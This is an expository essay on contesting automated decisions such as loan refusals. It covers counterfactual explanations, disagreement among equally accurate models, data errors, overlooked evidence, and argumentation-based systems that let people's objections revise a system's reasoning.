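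Models trained on real data can have such faults. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a neural network on 19,064 law students' records to predict who would pass the bar exam. Among students with an entrance exam score of 15, it rated those with a grade average of 2.7 more likely to pass than those with 3.5, probably in part because the training data were sparse in places. Wang and Gupta also trained a different kind of model, constrained so that better marks could never lower a student's rating. Its accuracy was about 95%, the same as the neural network's.

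They treat the constraint as an ethical rule that a model should not penalise people for good attributes. On this view, a student with a 3.5 average can object to how the network treats her grades even if nobody knows whether she would pass the bar. She would still have to show that a model without the fault would have given her the place.

### Reasons that ought to be enough

People also think about which reasons are sufficient for a decision. An applicant might believe that substantial savings and five years in the same job are enough to get a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues call this belief a reason rule and compare it with an anchor, which states conditions that are almost always enough for the model to refuse the loan.

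Let *A* be the set of records that meet the applicant's rule and *B* the set that meet the anchor, whose precision is 1 − δ. Theorem 3 says that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby if

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(A \cap B) > \delta$$

Suppose the anchor's precision is 0.95, and 12% of the altered records near the applicant's meet both the anchor and her rule. If her rule is correct, the lender should approve all of these records. But the model approves only 5% of the records that meet the anchor, which is at most 5% of all the altered records, so it wrongly refuses at least 7% of all the altered records.

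The theorem adds less than it seems to. If the applicant herself meets a rule that really is sufficient for approval, the refusal is wrong, and she does not need an anchor to prove it. To show that the decision may still be correct, Freiesleben and colleagues use the example of a person whom the reason rule does not cover.

The main difficulty for a refused loan applicant is proving what rule the lender's model applied. Heavy debts or an unstable work history can outweigh even a very high salary. An anchor explanation can show that the model refuses people like her whatever their savings, so she knows what to contest. She still has to convince the lender that her savings should have been enough.

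Under one anchor in the German loan data, the lender refused applicants who had a low code for the state of their current account and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Freiesleben and colleagues applied this anchor to someone whom the data classify as a good risk, so the refusal was a mistake. Only that later classification establishes the mistake, and the lender could not have had it when making the decision.

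### When accuracy is not the complaint

The three theorems concern errors in prediction, but a decision can be wrong for other reasons. If race helps to predict repayment, a model that uses it could make epistemically correct decisions and still discriminate. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge such ethical grounds for challenging a decision but leave them aside.

An explanation can prove more in these cases. Kenji, the rejected job applicant who would have been selected if he were white, doesn't have to wonder whether the error is in someone else's record. The wrong is that the decision about him depended on his race. Huang and Grote would let him rely on this counterfactual even if the search program counts an extra year of experience as a smaller change.

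Most discrimination complaints need more than this. According to the ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?*, seven companies rejected Kyle Behm, a young man with bipolar disorder, after he applied online for hourly jobs in 2012. His father, a lawyer, filed charges with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, alleging that the companies' personality tests discriminated against people with mental illness. The commission added the complaints against Kroger and PetSmart to an existing investigation.

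Huang and Grote consider how a counterfactual could have helped Behm: he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the personality test. If that is false, it is difficult to blame the test for his rejection. If it is true, he still has to show that his illness caused the low score and that the illness would have little effect on how well he did the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point. Another candidate with the same illness could receive the same explanation but have a much weaker case if the illness had affected his work.

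Behm also had to suspect the test in the first place. People often do not know which facts about themselves matter, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could help them decide what to ask the model.

Checking a model for discrimination can take many questions. Huang and Grote describe a rejected applicant who would still have been rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but would have got an interview if she were a white man. Changing one feature at a time would miss this. With *n* features that the employer should not use, each with two possible values, the number of combinations to check is

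$$2^n - 1$$

Two features can be changed in 3 combinations, five in 31 and ten in 1,023. If every change could only help the applicant, one test with all the changes made at once would be enough to rule out every combination. But in a complex model, one combination may help the applicant and another may hurt, so that single test could miss a combination that would change the decision. An employer's computer can run 1,023 tests quickly, but an applicant who is allowed only a few queries cannot. Huang and Grote accept such a limit because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Even a complete set of tests can miss discrimination through a proxy, such as a postcode in a segregated city.

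### Two people who know something the model does not

In another of Huang and Grote's cases, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The explanation is that the model would not have put him in the high-risk group if he were not vegan. The pattern is sensible in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron.

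The counterfactual gives him a fairly strong argument. It shows that the prediction depended on his diet, and his diagnosis is a reason to think the usual link between diet and fatigue does not apply to him. He needs to know a good deal about iron and anaemia to see this, which Huang and Grote consider a lot to ask.

But a prediction can be correct even if the model's reason for it is wrong. Thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so a doctor might accept everything Yaojun says and still consider him at high risk. The explanation has helped him find a flaw in how the model reached its prediction, but determining whether the prediction is wrong takes medical evidence about him.

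Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose true debt-to-income ratio is already low enough for the model to approve her, is in a stronger position than Ana and Beth, for whom the approved record describes somebody else. Aisha's describes her as she really is, so the bank cannot reply that the mistake may lie in how it treats other people. If the bank trusts its model on accurate data, it should approve her.

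Besides proof of her true ratio, she needs some luck to get this explanation at all. The mistake could come from a clerical error, outdated data or a wrong formula for the ratio, and Huang and Grote point out that such errors tend to be random. A program that looks for the smallest change would choose the feature with the error only by chance.

### Enough for a review

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that standard explanations are not enough to get a decision overturned. Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactuals, but they require less of them. They distinguish between enough evidence to start a review (the triggering standard) and enough to reverse the decision (the overturning standard). Their definition of contestability requires only the triggering standard, which is met by evidence of a serious possibility of error.

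Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for a challenge, but they consider it a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. If any such error were enough, almost every refused applicant could demand a review. The two positions therefore disagree about which explanations show a serious possibility of error.

The standard for granting a review should be lower than the standard for reversing a decision, because granting a review by mistake does less harm. Suppose a review costs the lender 50 euros and a wrong refusal costs the applicant 1,000. A review is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that it will find and correct a mistake. A reversal commits the lender's money, so it requires good evidence that the applicant is likely enough to repay.

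Ana's counterfactual should not be enough to get her even a review. Everyone just below a threshold has an approved record nearby, so a rule that accepted her evidence would amount to reviewing everyone close to the threshold. That can be a sensible policy, but following it does not require an explanation of any decision. Selbst and Barocas imagine a credit union whose staff look at every applicant with an estimated default risk between 40% and 60%. Ana and Beth each have an estimated risk of 60%, so both would get a review there without asking.

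A lender without such a policy should still review Beth's refusal. Her counterfactual shows that the model treated her own income in a way that conflicts with a rule the lender probably accepts. Kenji's counterfactual about race is a stronger reason for a review and may be enough to set the decision aside, though the employer would then still have to decide whether to hire him.

A review can also supply the evidence missing from Beth's argument. She cannot find out whether borrowers with incomes around 0.74 repaid, but the lender has approved such people and can check their accounts. If well over half of a large group repaid, and higher income makes repayment more likely, the lender should approve Beth too. If most defaulted, her argument fails, and the lender has learned that it was approving people it should have refused.

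## Evidence that can overturn a decision

Repayment accounts could settle Beth's case because they help show whether the lender decided correctly, while a counterfactual only describes the lender's model. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence that should lead a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a refusal: disagreement among equally good models, mistakes in the applicant's data, and facts about her that the model was never given. An applicant who can prove a mistake in her data has the strongest case. Disagreement among models is a good reason for a review, but it proves less about her refusal than it first appears.

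### Equally good models that disagree

Developers make many choices that the data do not settle. They may pick a type of model for good reasons, follow convention in setting how fast it learns, and leave its starting values to chance. Other choices would have produced a different model with about the same accuracy. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. They usually define it by accuracy, as Singh and Castillo do in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026):

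$$\mathcal{R} = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h) \leq L(h^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

Here 𝓗 is a type of model, *L(h)* is the error rate of model *h*, *h\** is the model with the lowest error rate, and ε is a small margin. Freiesleben and colleagues also require the models to come from the same training process, so that they all reflect the developers' knowledge of the subject. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the set give different predictions for the same person.

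Suppose a lender trains 100 of these models, and 62 would refuse an applicant while 38 would approve her. Some of them must be wrong about her. If refusal is the epistemically correct decision (the one that her true features and the lender's threshold call for), the 38 are wrong. If approval is correct, the 62 are wrong. Either way, at least 38% of the models make a mistake. Theorem 4 states this in general:

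$$\mathbb{P}_H\bigl(\hat d(x) \neq d(x)\bigr) \ \geq\ \min\bigl\{\mathbb{P}_H(\hat d(x) = 1),\ \mathbb{P}_H(\hat d(x) = 0)\bigr\}$$

The theorem treats *H*, the choices made in training, as random, and assumes that the lender has recorded her features correctly.

Before anyone knows what it decides, a model drawn at random from this training process has at least a 38% chance of being wrong about the applicant. She already knows that the lender's model refused her, so it would be a mistake to tell her that this bound applies to her refusal. If refusal is correct, all 62 refusing models are right, and the 38 errors are approvals that she would never have contested. To find the chance that her refusal is wrong, the lender would need to know how often applicants with a similar split should be approved. If one in ten should be, the chance is 10%.

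The lender might object that it did not pick its model at random, but tested all 100 and kept the best. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, give a reason to doubt that this helps much. They trained 1,000 classifiers for medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in some random starting values. Accuracy varied by up to 16% within a group, but statistical tests could show only two of the 1,000 models to be worse than the best in their group. Models that did well on one set of test images often did worse on another, so choosing the top scorer was close to choosing at random.

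Agreement among models does not prove a decision right either. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every model in a group misclassified. The estimate tends to be too low when the lender trains only a few models. If each model has a 38% chance of approving the applicant and the lender compares only two, they will agree more often than not, making the estimate zero. The estimate will average about 0.24.

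### How much equally good models disagree

Singh and Castillo studied alternatives to RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measured disagreement between models on several datasets, including the COMPAS data on American defendants. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one model disagreed with the others.

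| Study | Prediction | Models compared | Cases with any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Castillo | Reoffending, Catalonia | 78 | About 30% |
| Frohnapfel and colleagues | Reoffending, COMPAS | 500 | 48% |
| Frohnapfel and colleagues | Reoffending, COMPAS | Over 2 million | 52% |
| Lockfisch and colleagues | Blood cell images (lowest rate) | 50 | 1.2% |
| Lockfisch and colleagues | Breast ultrasound (highest rate) | 50 | 50% |

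*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also reports rates of up to about 50% and adds that a larger set of good models does not necessarily produce more disagreement.

These figures count a person as affected even if only one model out of hundreds gives a different prediction. Two models picked at random from the Catalan set gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen prisoner 91% of the time. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models may agree more than usual because all the models had to meet extra conditions, including that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's risk score. If so, a rule like the one Beth's refusal violated could also make decisions less arbitrary.

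A lender that reviewed every applicant for whom the models gave different decisions might have to review half of them. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore calculate a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models that give the minority decision. The applicant's ratio is 0.38, equal to the estimate from Theorem 4. The researchers recommend human review of cases with high ratios and suggest that an institution could store a small number of alternative models for this purpose.

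The institution could still make its ratios look low through its choice of models. In one of Frohnapfel and colleagues' experiments, half of the invented cases were impossible to predict, so good models should have split evenly on them. A set of 10,000 models trained on the same data sample missed much of this disagreement, while 200 models trained on varied samples captured most of it. Freiesleben and colleagues would require lenders to draw their models at random and without regard to the applicant's features, which would stop a lender from selecting models that agree about the applicant.

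Even an honestly reported ratio does not distinguish a borderline applicant from one the lender knows very little about. With a threshold of 0.5, all 100 models might estimate her chance of repaying at between 0.48 and 0.52, and the lender would then lose little by approving her. If some models instead estimate 0.2 and others 0.8, the lender should find out more about her. In Catalonia, most disagreement concerned prisoners close to the threshold.

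### What disagreement entitles her to

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that someone refused a loan may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The lender chose between the models for reasons unrelated to her, so neither model's output is a sufficient reason to refuse or approve the loan. But if the lender has 100 models and most of them would refuse her, it could reasonably answer that it will follow the majority.

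Singh and Castillo propose settling such doubts in the prisoner's favour by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal" because it automatically grants what a successful objection would win. Among people released in 2019, the policy wrongly predicted that 28% of those who did not reoffend would do so, compared with 43% for single models trained only for accuracy. But it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the single models.

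The policy suits criminal justice, which has a long-standing principle that doubt should favour the accused. It is harder to justify for loans. If a lender approved anyone whom at least one model would approve, adding a model could increase the number of approvals but never reduce it. The lender would pay for the additional defaults, and some borrowers would take on debts they could not repay.

Disagreement between models also matters less when people make the final decision without relying heavily on the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers built two similarly accurate models, which placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Showing the officers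 the more favourable score did not meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, so a rejected applicant there could not argue that she would probably have got in with the other model. But the officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and there is no comparable check when a lender refuses people automatically.

### Mistakes in the record

Suppose both defaults on the refused applicant's file belong to a stranger with the same name. Subtracting the 0.3 that SHAP attributes to the defaults from her score of 0.8 gives 0.5, but her score with a corrected file could be different.

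The two can differ enough to change the decision. When the model has her low income and stable job but not her defaults, the expected score is 0.4. This is an average over people with different numbers of defaults. Suppose that a fifth of applicants have two recent defaults, the rest have none, and defaults are unrelated to the other features. Her score without defaults, *s*, then has to satisfy

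$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times s = 0.4$$

which gives a score of 0.3. A strict lender that refuses anyone above 0.4 would approve her at 0.3 but refuse her at 0.5, so relying on the subtraction could cost her the loan. In practice, nobody needs to do this calculation, because the lender can run the model on the corrected record.

The correction has to cover everything the mistake affected. If the lender also uses a credit score that another company calculated from the same false defaults, deleting the defaults but keeping the old score would produce another wrong result.

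Theorem 5 states when such a mistake is enough to show that the decision was wrong. Let *x* be her true record and *x̃* the one on file:

$$\hat d(x) = d(x) \ \text{ and } \ \hat d(x) \neq \hat d(\tilde x) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \hat d(\tilde x) \neq d(x)$$

If the model decides correctly on her true record, and this decision differs from the one she received, then the one she received was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the model is correct on every record, which no lender could promise, but their proof only requires it to be correct on hers. As with Aisha's debt-to-income ratio, a lender that trusts its model on accurate data can hardly dispute that the model is correct on her true record.

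An applicant may have trouble finding the mistake because she usually knows only the information she entered. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that lenders combine this information with their own databases and with public records such as court judgments. Her employment status may be out of date, or her credit history may list the same debt twice. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore have lenders tell her what information they used and give her what-if access, letting her see the model's output for a limited number of alternative records that she chooses.

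What-if access can save an applicant a lot of work. If she finds three mistakes, she can learn which ones affected the decision before she starts collecting proof. It also helps when the correct figure is uncertain, for example when a self-employed applicant's income varies between 1,800 and 2,200 euros a month. If the model would approve her at every figure in that range, she only has to prove that her income falls within it.

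If the model still rejects her application after the lender removes the stranger's defaults, the mistake did not determine the outcome, and she needs another ground for her challenge.

### Facts the model never received

A decision can be wrong even if the model is good and the record is accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for facts that would change the epistemically correct decision if they were added. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces drafts, handwritten notes and a version history showing that she wrote the text herself. A detection program that received only the finished text could not have taken these into account.

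A loan applicant whose defaults came from a short illness, and who has paid on time ever since, may have evidence of this kind. Whether it is strong enough depends on how much more common it is among people who repay. Suppose that 30% of applicants with her recorded features would repay, and the lender requires more than 50%. If 40% of those who would repay could show a history like hers, but only 10% of those who would default, her chance of repaying is

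$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.63$$

and the lender should approve her. If 30% of those who would default could show the same history, her chance is only about 0.36. The illness would then be a relevant fact but not an overruling one.

The case for considering such evidence rests on the principle of total evidence, which Freiesleben and colleagues take from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. It holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them. They add that new evidence cannot make a decision maker's expected results worse if it costs almost nothing to obtain. Theorem 6 applies this idea to errors. Let *X* be the features the model uses and *E* the additional evidence, and suppose that the lender knows the true probabilities in both cases:

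$$\mathbb{P}(d^* \neq d_{X,E}) \ \leq\ \mathbb{P}(d^* \neq d_X)$$

Here *d\** is the decision that matches what the person would actually do, so the theorem implies that more evidence never increases the expected share of wrong decisions.

Freiesleben and colleagues state this for any threshold, but it can fail when the threshold is not 0.5. For example, a lender that requires more than a 70% chance of repayment would approve all 200 applicants if each had a 75% chance. If further evidence then showed that half of them have a 65% chance and the other half an 85% chance, the lender would approve only the second half.

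| | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People approved | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong approvals | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong refusals | 0 | 65 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 25% | 40% |
| Cost at 7 per wrong approval and 3 per wrong refusal | 350 | 300 |

The error rate rises because the lender now refuses 100 people, most of whom would have repaid. The mistake in the proof is to assume that the lender's rule makes the fewest possible errors. In general, a rule does this only if it approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which means a threshold of 0.5.

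The last row of the table shows how to repair the theorem. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense for a lender that considers a wrong approval 7/3 times as bad as a wrong refusal. With errors weighted in that proportion, the evidence reduces their total from 350 to 300. For a threshold τ, the corrected theorem gives each wrong approval a weight of τ and each wrong refusal a weight of 1 − τ. With these weights, more evidence never increases the expected total.

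The principle still holds after this correction, but it serves the lender's aims and not necessarily those of applicants. In the example, 65 people who would have repaid lose their loans because the lender learned more about them. Someone who has already been refused risks less, since the worst new evidence can do is leave the refusal in place. But she also chooses what to submit, and she might send a doctor's letter about her illness without mentioning that she has just lost her job. A lender that follows the principle should ask about her present circumstances before it approves the loan.

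The theorem also assumes that the lender knows how the evidence changes her chance of repaying. In practice, the lender has no model that includes illness, and perhaps few past cases like hers. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that she would have to explain why the evidence matters, and that the two sides would often negotiate. They consider such evidence especially important when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person. A high conflict ratio could therefore prompt the lender to invite more evidence from her. Some mistakes will remain whatever the lender asks. They give the example of an applicant whose circumstances all count against her but who would later win the lottery and repay.

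### Repeated queries and case workers

Huang and Grote compare the case worker who would help someone query the model several times with a doctor seeing a patient who has an unexplained headache. The patient knows how she lives but may not realise which of her habits matter, and the doctor knows what to ask. The case worker would know the relevant law and statistics and remember what had worked for others.

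When an applicant has only a few queries, their order matters. Huang and Grote suggest either testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the queries over different kinds of features, such as finances and demographics. They would also extend model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its performance, to list the features that matter most on average. An applicant with five queries might first test whether the result changes when the defaults she doesn't recognise are removed. If it does, she can stop querying and collect proof.

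Queries are well suited to checking whether a mistake in the record affected the decision. They can't measure predictive multiplicity, because they only reach the model the lender uses. They also can't test the effect of an illness if the model has no field for it. The case worker may be more useful in that situation, since she can ask about the illness and help the applicant document it.

The limit on queries is meant to protect private data and stop people from reconstructing the model, but even a small limit may not be enough. A linear formula with three features and a constant has only four unknown numbers, so four well-chosen queries that return exact scores would reveal it. Answering only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less, but the applicant would not learn how close she came to approval.

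Freiesleben and colleagues concede that queries may also expose a company's trade secrets. A case worker with a duty of confidentiality could run the queries and report only what the applicant needs. The applicant would have to trust the case worker, whose job should therefore not depend on the lender.

Another objection is that people who understand a model can game it, for example by moving money between accounts to look like safer borrowers. Huang and Grote note that people who are already privileged find this easier, so it could increase inequality. This objection is stronger against advice for future applications than against challenges to past decisions. If the lender accepts only proof of what was true when it made the decision, an applicant can't help her challenge by changing her accounts afterwards. She could still use what she learned about the model the next time she applies,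 or pass it on to others.

The remaining objection is cost. Lenders would have to train more models, answer queries and read what applicants send, and somebody would have to pay the case workers. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decision maker cannot afford to support challenges, automating the decision at all may be questionable. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable, but point out that relying on experts to check models instead would leave individuals without a say in their own cases.

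Showing every applicant her record and rerunning the model after a correction is cheap, and does not require her to know anything about the model. A lender can measure disagreement automatically once it has trained the alternative models. Case workers are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for applicants whose records are accurate but who still have a plausible reason to think the refusal was wrong.

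## Systems that accept objections and revise their reasoning

A lender may accept an applicant's proof that her defaults came from a short illness but be unable to enter it into its model, which has no field for illness. A reviewer can override the score by hand, but the model will still give the next applicant with the same history the same score. Some researchers therefore design systems in which an objection becomes part of the calculation.

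*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between contesting an output, the reasoning behind it, and the whole model. Its example is a lender whose model consists of readable rules. The model approves people in continuous employment and refuses everyone else. It counts people as continuously employed only if they have a job and have taken no career breaks.

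An applicant who took a career break can contest the refusal, for instance with evidence that her employer encouraged her to take the break for training. Someone who was on parental leave can contest the reasoning, by objecting to a rule that treats such leave as an interruption. She has to see the rule to do this. She could learn from a SHAP contribution that career breaks counted against her, but not that they did so by making her employment count as discontinuous. A regulator could contest the whole model without referring to any particular applicant, because the model's definition of continuous employment puts everyone who takes parental leave at a disadvantage.

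Leofante and colleagues call for explanations, grounds for a challenge and a way to exchange arguments. They also want the system itself to be able to assess the grounds and revise its decision-making if they are good. Without this assessment, a lending system that revised its decisions in response to objections would give a loan to anyone who objected. In the loan example, a suitable revision would be an exception for training and parental leave.

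Their paper is a proposal, and they expect combining these parts into a working system to take considerable engineering. They recommend building it on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments that attack or support one another.

### An argument graph for a loan

An argument graph is a network of such arguments. Each argument starts with a weight between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule then calculates its strength from its weight and the strengths of the arguments that attack or support it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a rule called DF-QuAD. It first combines the strengths of all the attackers, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on, into one number *A*, and those of the supporters into another number *S*:

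$$A = 1 - \prod_i (1 - a_i) \qquad\qquad S = 1 - \prod_j (1 - s_j)$$

Either number is 0 if there are no arguments on that side. An argument with weight *w* then has the strength

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} w - w\,(A - S) & \text{if } A > S \\ w + (1 - w)\,(S - A) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the two sides are equally strong, the argument keeps its original weight. Otherwise, the stronger side moves the weight towards 0 or 1, and a wider gap between the sides moves it further.

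The refused loan applicant has two recent defaults and a stable job. Leaving her income aside, the lender might start the conclusion "refuse" at a neutral 0.5. "Two recent defaults" supports it with a weight of 0.8, and "stable job" attacks it with a weight of 0.3. The gap between the two sides is 0.5, so the strength of "refuse" is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.3) = 0.75$$

The lender refuses anyone for whom this number is above 0.5. The applicant now adds the argument "those defaults are a namesake's", with a weight of 0.9, which attacks the argument about the defaults. The calculation becomes

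$$0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.08 \qquad\qquad 0.5 - 0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.08) = 0.39$$

and the lender grants the loan.

| Argument | Weight | Strength before her objection | Strength after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those defaults are a namesake's | 0.9 | – | 0.90 |
| Two recent defaults | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Stable job | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Refuse | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

She could add her illness in the same way, although the system's builders didn't plan for it. But her objections can change the decision only if the lender uses the graph to make it. If the lender uses the graph only to explain a separate credit model, she can lower "refuse" to 0.39 in the graph while the model still gives her a risk score of 0.8.

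Freedman and colleagues proved that adding an argument against a conclusion to such a graph, or giving an existing one more weight, never makes the conclusion stronger, and that doing the same with an argument in its favour never makes it weaker. An argument counts against the conclusion if there is an odd number of attacks between the two, and otherwise counts in its favour. The namesake objection attacks a reason for refusal, so it is one attack away and counts against refusal. If the lender replied to the objection that the dates of birth match, the reply would be two attacks away and would count in favour of refusal.

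This guarantee is more than a language model offers when someone argues with it in a chat, but an objection may still have no effect. If the lender gave the argument "our credit policy requires refusal" a weight of 1, *S* would be 1, and no opposing argument with a strength below 1 could bring "refuse" down to 0.5, so the applicant would have to attack the policy argument itself.

The guarantee also requires each argument to reach the conclusion by only one route. An illness might explain the applicant's defaults but also cast doubt on her job security, so it would help her by one route and hurt her by the other. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* that in graphs with several routes, raising a weight a little can strengthen a conclusion, but raising the weight further can weaken that conclusion.

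### Which weights would have to change

Kampik and colleagues want to show people what would reverse a result. A strength change explanation gives some of the arguments new weights that would produce the desired conclusion, and the best one changes the weights by the smallest total amount. In the loan graph as it stood before the applicant objected, the lender would approve her if the weight of the defaults fell from 0.8 to just below 0.3, or if the weight of her stable job rose from 0.3 to just above 0.8.

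The two changes are the same size, but she has evidence only for the first. Like a counterfactual, the explanation does not establish whether the decision should be reversed.

Sometimes no such change exists. If the lender lets applicants dispute only arguments that don't affect the conclusion, no objection can succeed. An auditor could prove this from the graph before anyone appeals.

Finding a successful change is harder in larger graphs. Kampik and colleagues tested a program that searched for weights that would put the conclusions in a particular order, using random graphs arranged in layers like a neural network. The program succeeded in 99–100% of cases when it could change every weight, in 24–87% when it could change only the middle layers, depending on the graph's shape, and in 0–3% when it could change only the first layer. Some searches failed because no solution existed, and others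 may have stopped too early. If the first layer stands for facts about an applicant, the result suggests that correcting facts alone may often be insufficient in a large graph. However, random graphs are weak evidence about real loan decisions.

### Arguments written by a language model

Writing the arguments and choosing their weights for every applicant would take a lender's staff a long time. Freedman and colleagues give the task to a language model. The model receives a claim and writes one argument for it and one against it. It can also write an argument for and an argument against each of those, which makes seven in total, counting the claim. In response to a separate prompt, it rates how convincing each argument is. DF-QuAD then calculates the strength of the claim, and the system classifies the claim as true if the result is above 0.5.

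They tested several language models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets covered common misconceptions, questions that require planning a line of reasoning, and medical exams. The table gives the share of claims that two of the models classified correctly when the graphs had one argument on each side.

| Model and claims | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, model rates the claim first |
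|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Using the graph lowers accuracy only slightly if the language model first rates the claim itself. If the claim instead starts at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments count, accuracy is 4 to 12 points lower than when the model answers directly. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may write better arguments.

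This difference matters for contestability because the initial rating rests on no argument that anyone could attack. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the opposing one 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. With a neutral initial rating, these two arguments would have raised the claim only to 0.575, so the language model must have rated it at about 0.71 before considering either.

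In a loan decision, such a rating could cause a good objection to fail. If the language model had started "refuse" at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the namesake objection would have lowered it only to 0.70, and the applicant would still have been refused the loan after disproving the main reason for refusing her.

Freedman and colleagues also show how a user can correct a result. Their system had wrongly classified a claim as false, partly because it gave a weight of 0.9 to an opposing argument that contained a fallacy. Reducing the weight to 0.5 changed the result to true. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes a program that lets people make such changes for any yes-or-no decision. But a user who mistakenly reduced the weight of a sound argument could just as easily make a correct result wrong. Freedman and colleagues had not yet tested how well people use the system.

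### Corrections that carry over to later cases

If a lender builds a new graph for every applicant, the next person who took a career break for training has to make the same objection. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) call this local contestability in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. In a globally contestable system, a correction prompted by one case can also improve decisions about others.

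ArgEval uses a language model to read policy documents and build one general graph of arguments for each option. Every argument has a condition that specifies when it applies. For each case, the language model extracts the relevant facts, and the program removes the arguments whose conditions those facts do not meet. DF-QuAD then rates each option using the remaining arguments. Since all cases share the same general graphs, a change to an argument in one of them affects every later case to which that argument applies.

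Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients, and an oncologist advised on the rules that determined the right answers. The best version of ArgEval matched 88% of the right answers and the worst matched 44%. Two language models that directly rated the treatments matched 88% and 86%. Dejl and colleagues think ArgEval's results varied so much because any fault in a general graph affects all the patients.

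They then took a version that had agreed with 80% of the answers and examined its recommendations for a single patient. It had rated two unsuitable treatments too highly: a large dose of radiotherapy, although the patient was elderly, and surgery on a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. They adjusted the weights of the arguments about the radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions so that the language model would identify the reasons against operating on the thalamus. Agreement across all the patients rose to 88%.

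This is a large gain from correcting one case, but the invented patients were much more alike than real patients are. They differed in only five respects, and a third of them had a tumour in the thalamus, so clarifying the descriptions could affect the advice on surgery for 120 patients. The researchers also made the corrections themselves, with the right answers available, and left studies with users to future work.

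A lender with a system like ArgEval would have to decide which corrections to apply beyond the case that prompted them. An exception for parental leave belongs in the general graph, because the same reasoning applies to everyone who takes it. The objection that a default belonged to a woman's namesake applies only to her case. If the lender reduced the weight of defaults in the general graph in response, it would start approving people who really had defaulted. A mistaken correction to the general graph does more harm than a mistaken correction to one decision, so it should require more evidence, such as a test on past cases.

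### Checking decisions against written norms

Other designs test whether a decision complied with a norm, instead of weighing the reasons for and against it. Henin and Le Métayer built their requirement of an outside norm into Algocate, a system they demonstrated on credit decisions. The model's own output cannot serve as the standard for judging that output. A lender defending a refusal in Algocate must also provide evidence that the norm applies to the case.

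*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking directly whether a decision broke a rule, which an explanation does not reveal. An organisation's lawyers and developers list the laws and policies that apply to the system and translate them into conditions that a program can test. They then discuss these conditions with others in the organisation and, where possible, with users and regulators, to produce a "compliance contract". When somebody contests a decision, the program checks whether the system met the conditions in that case, so nobody has to understand how the model works.

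One example is Lufthansa's pricing algorithm, which raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa at first responded that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German regulator cleared the company but said that automation was no excuse. A compliance contract for this algorithm could require that cheaper seats sell out before more expensive ones go on sale, and that prices for each class of seat stay within 30% of their average over the previous five years on the same route and day.

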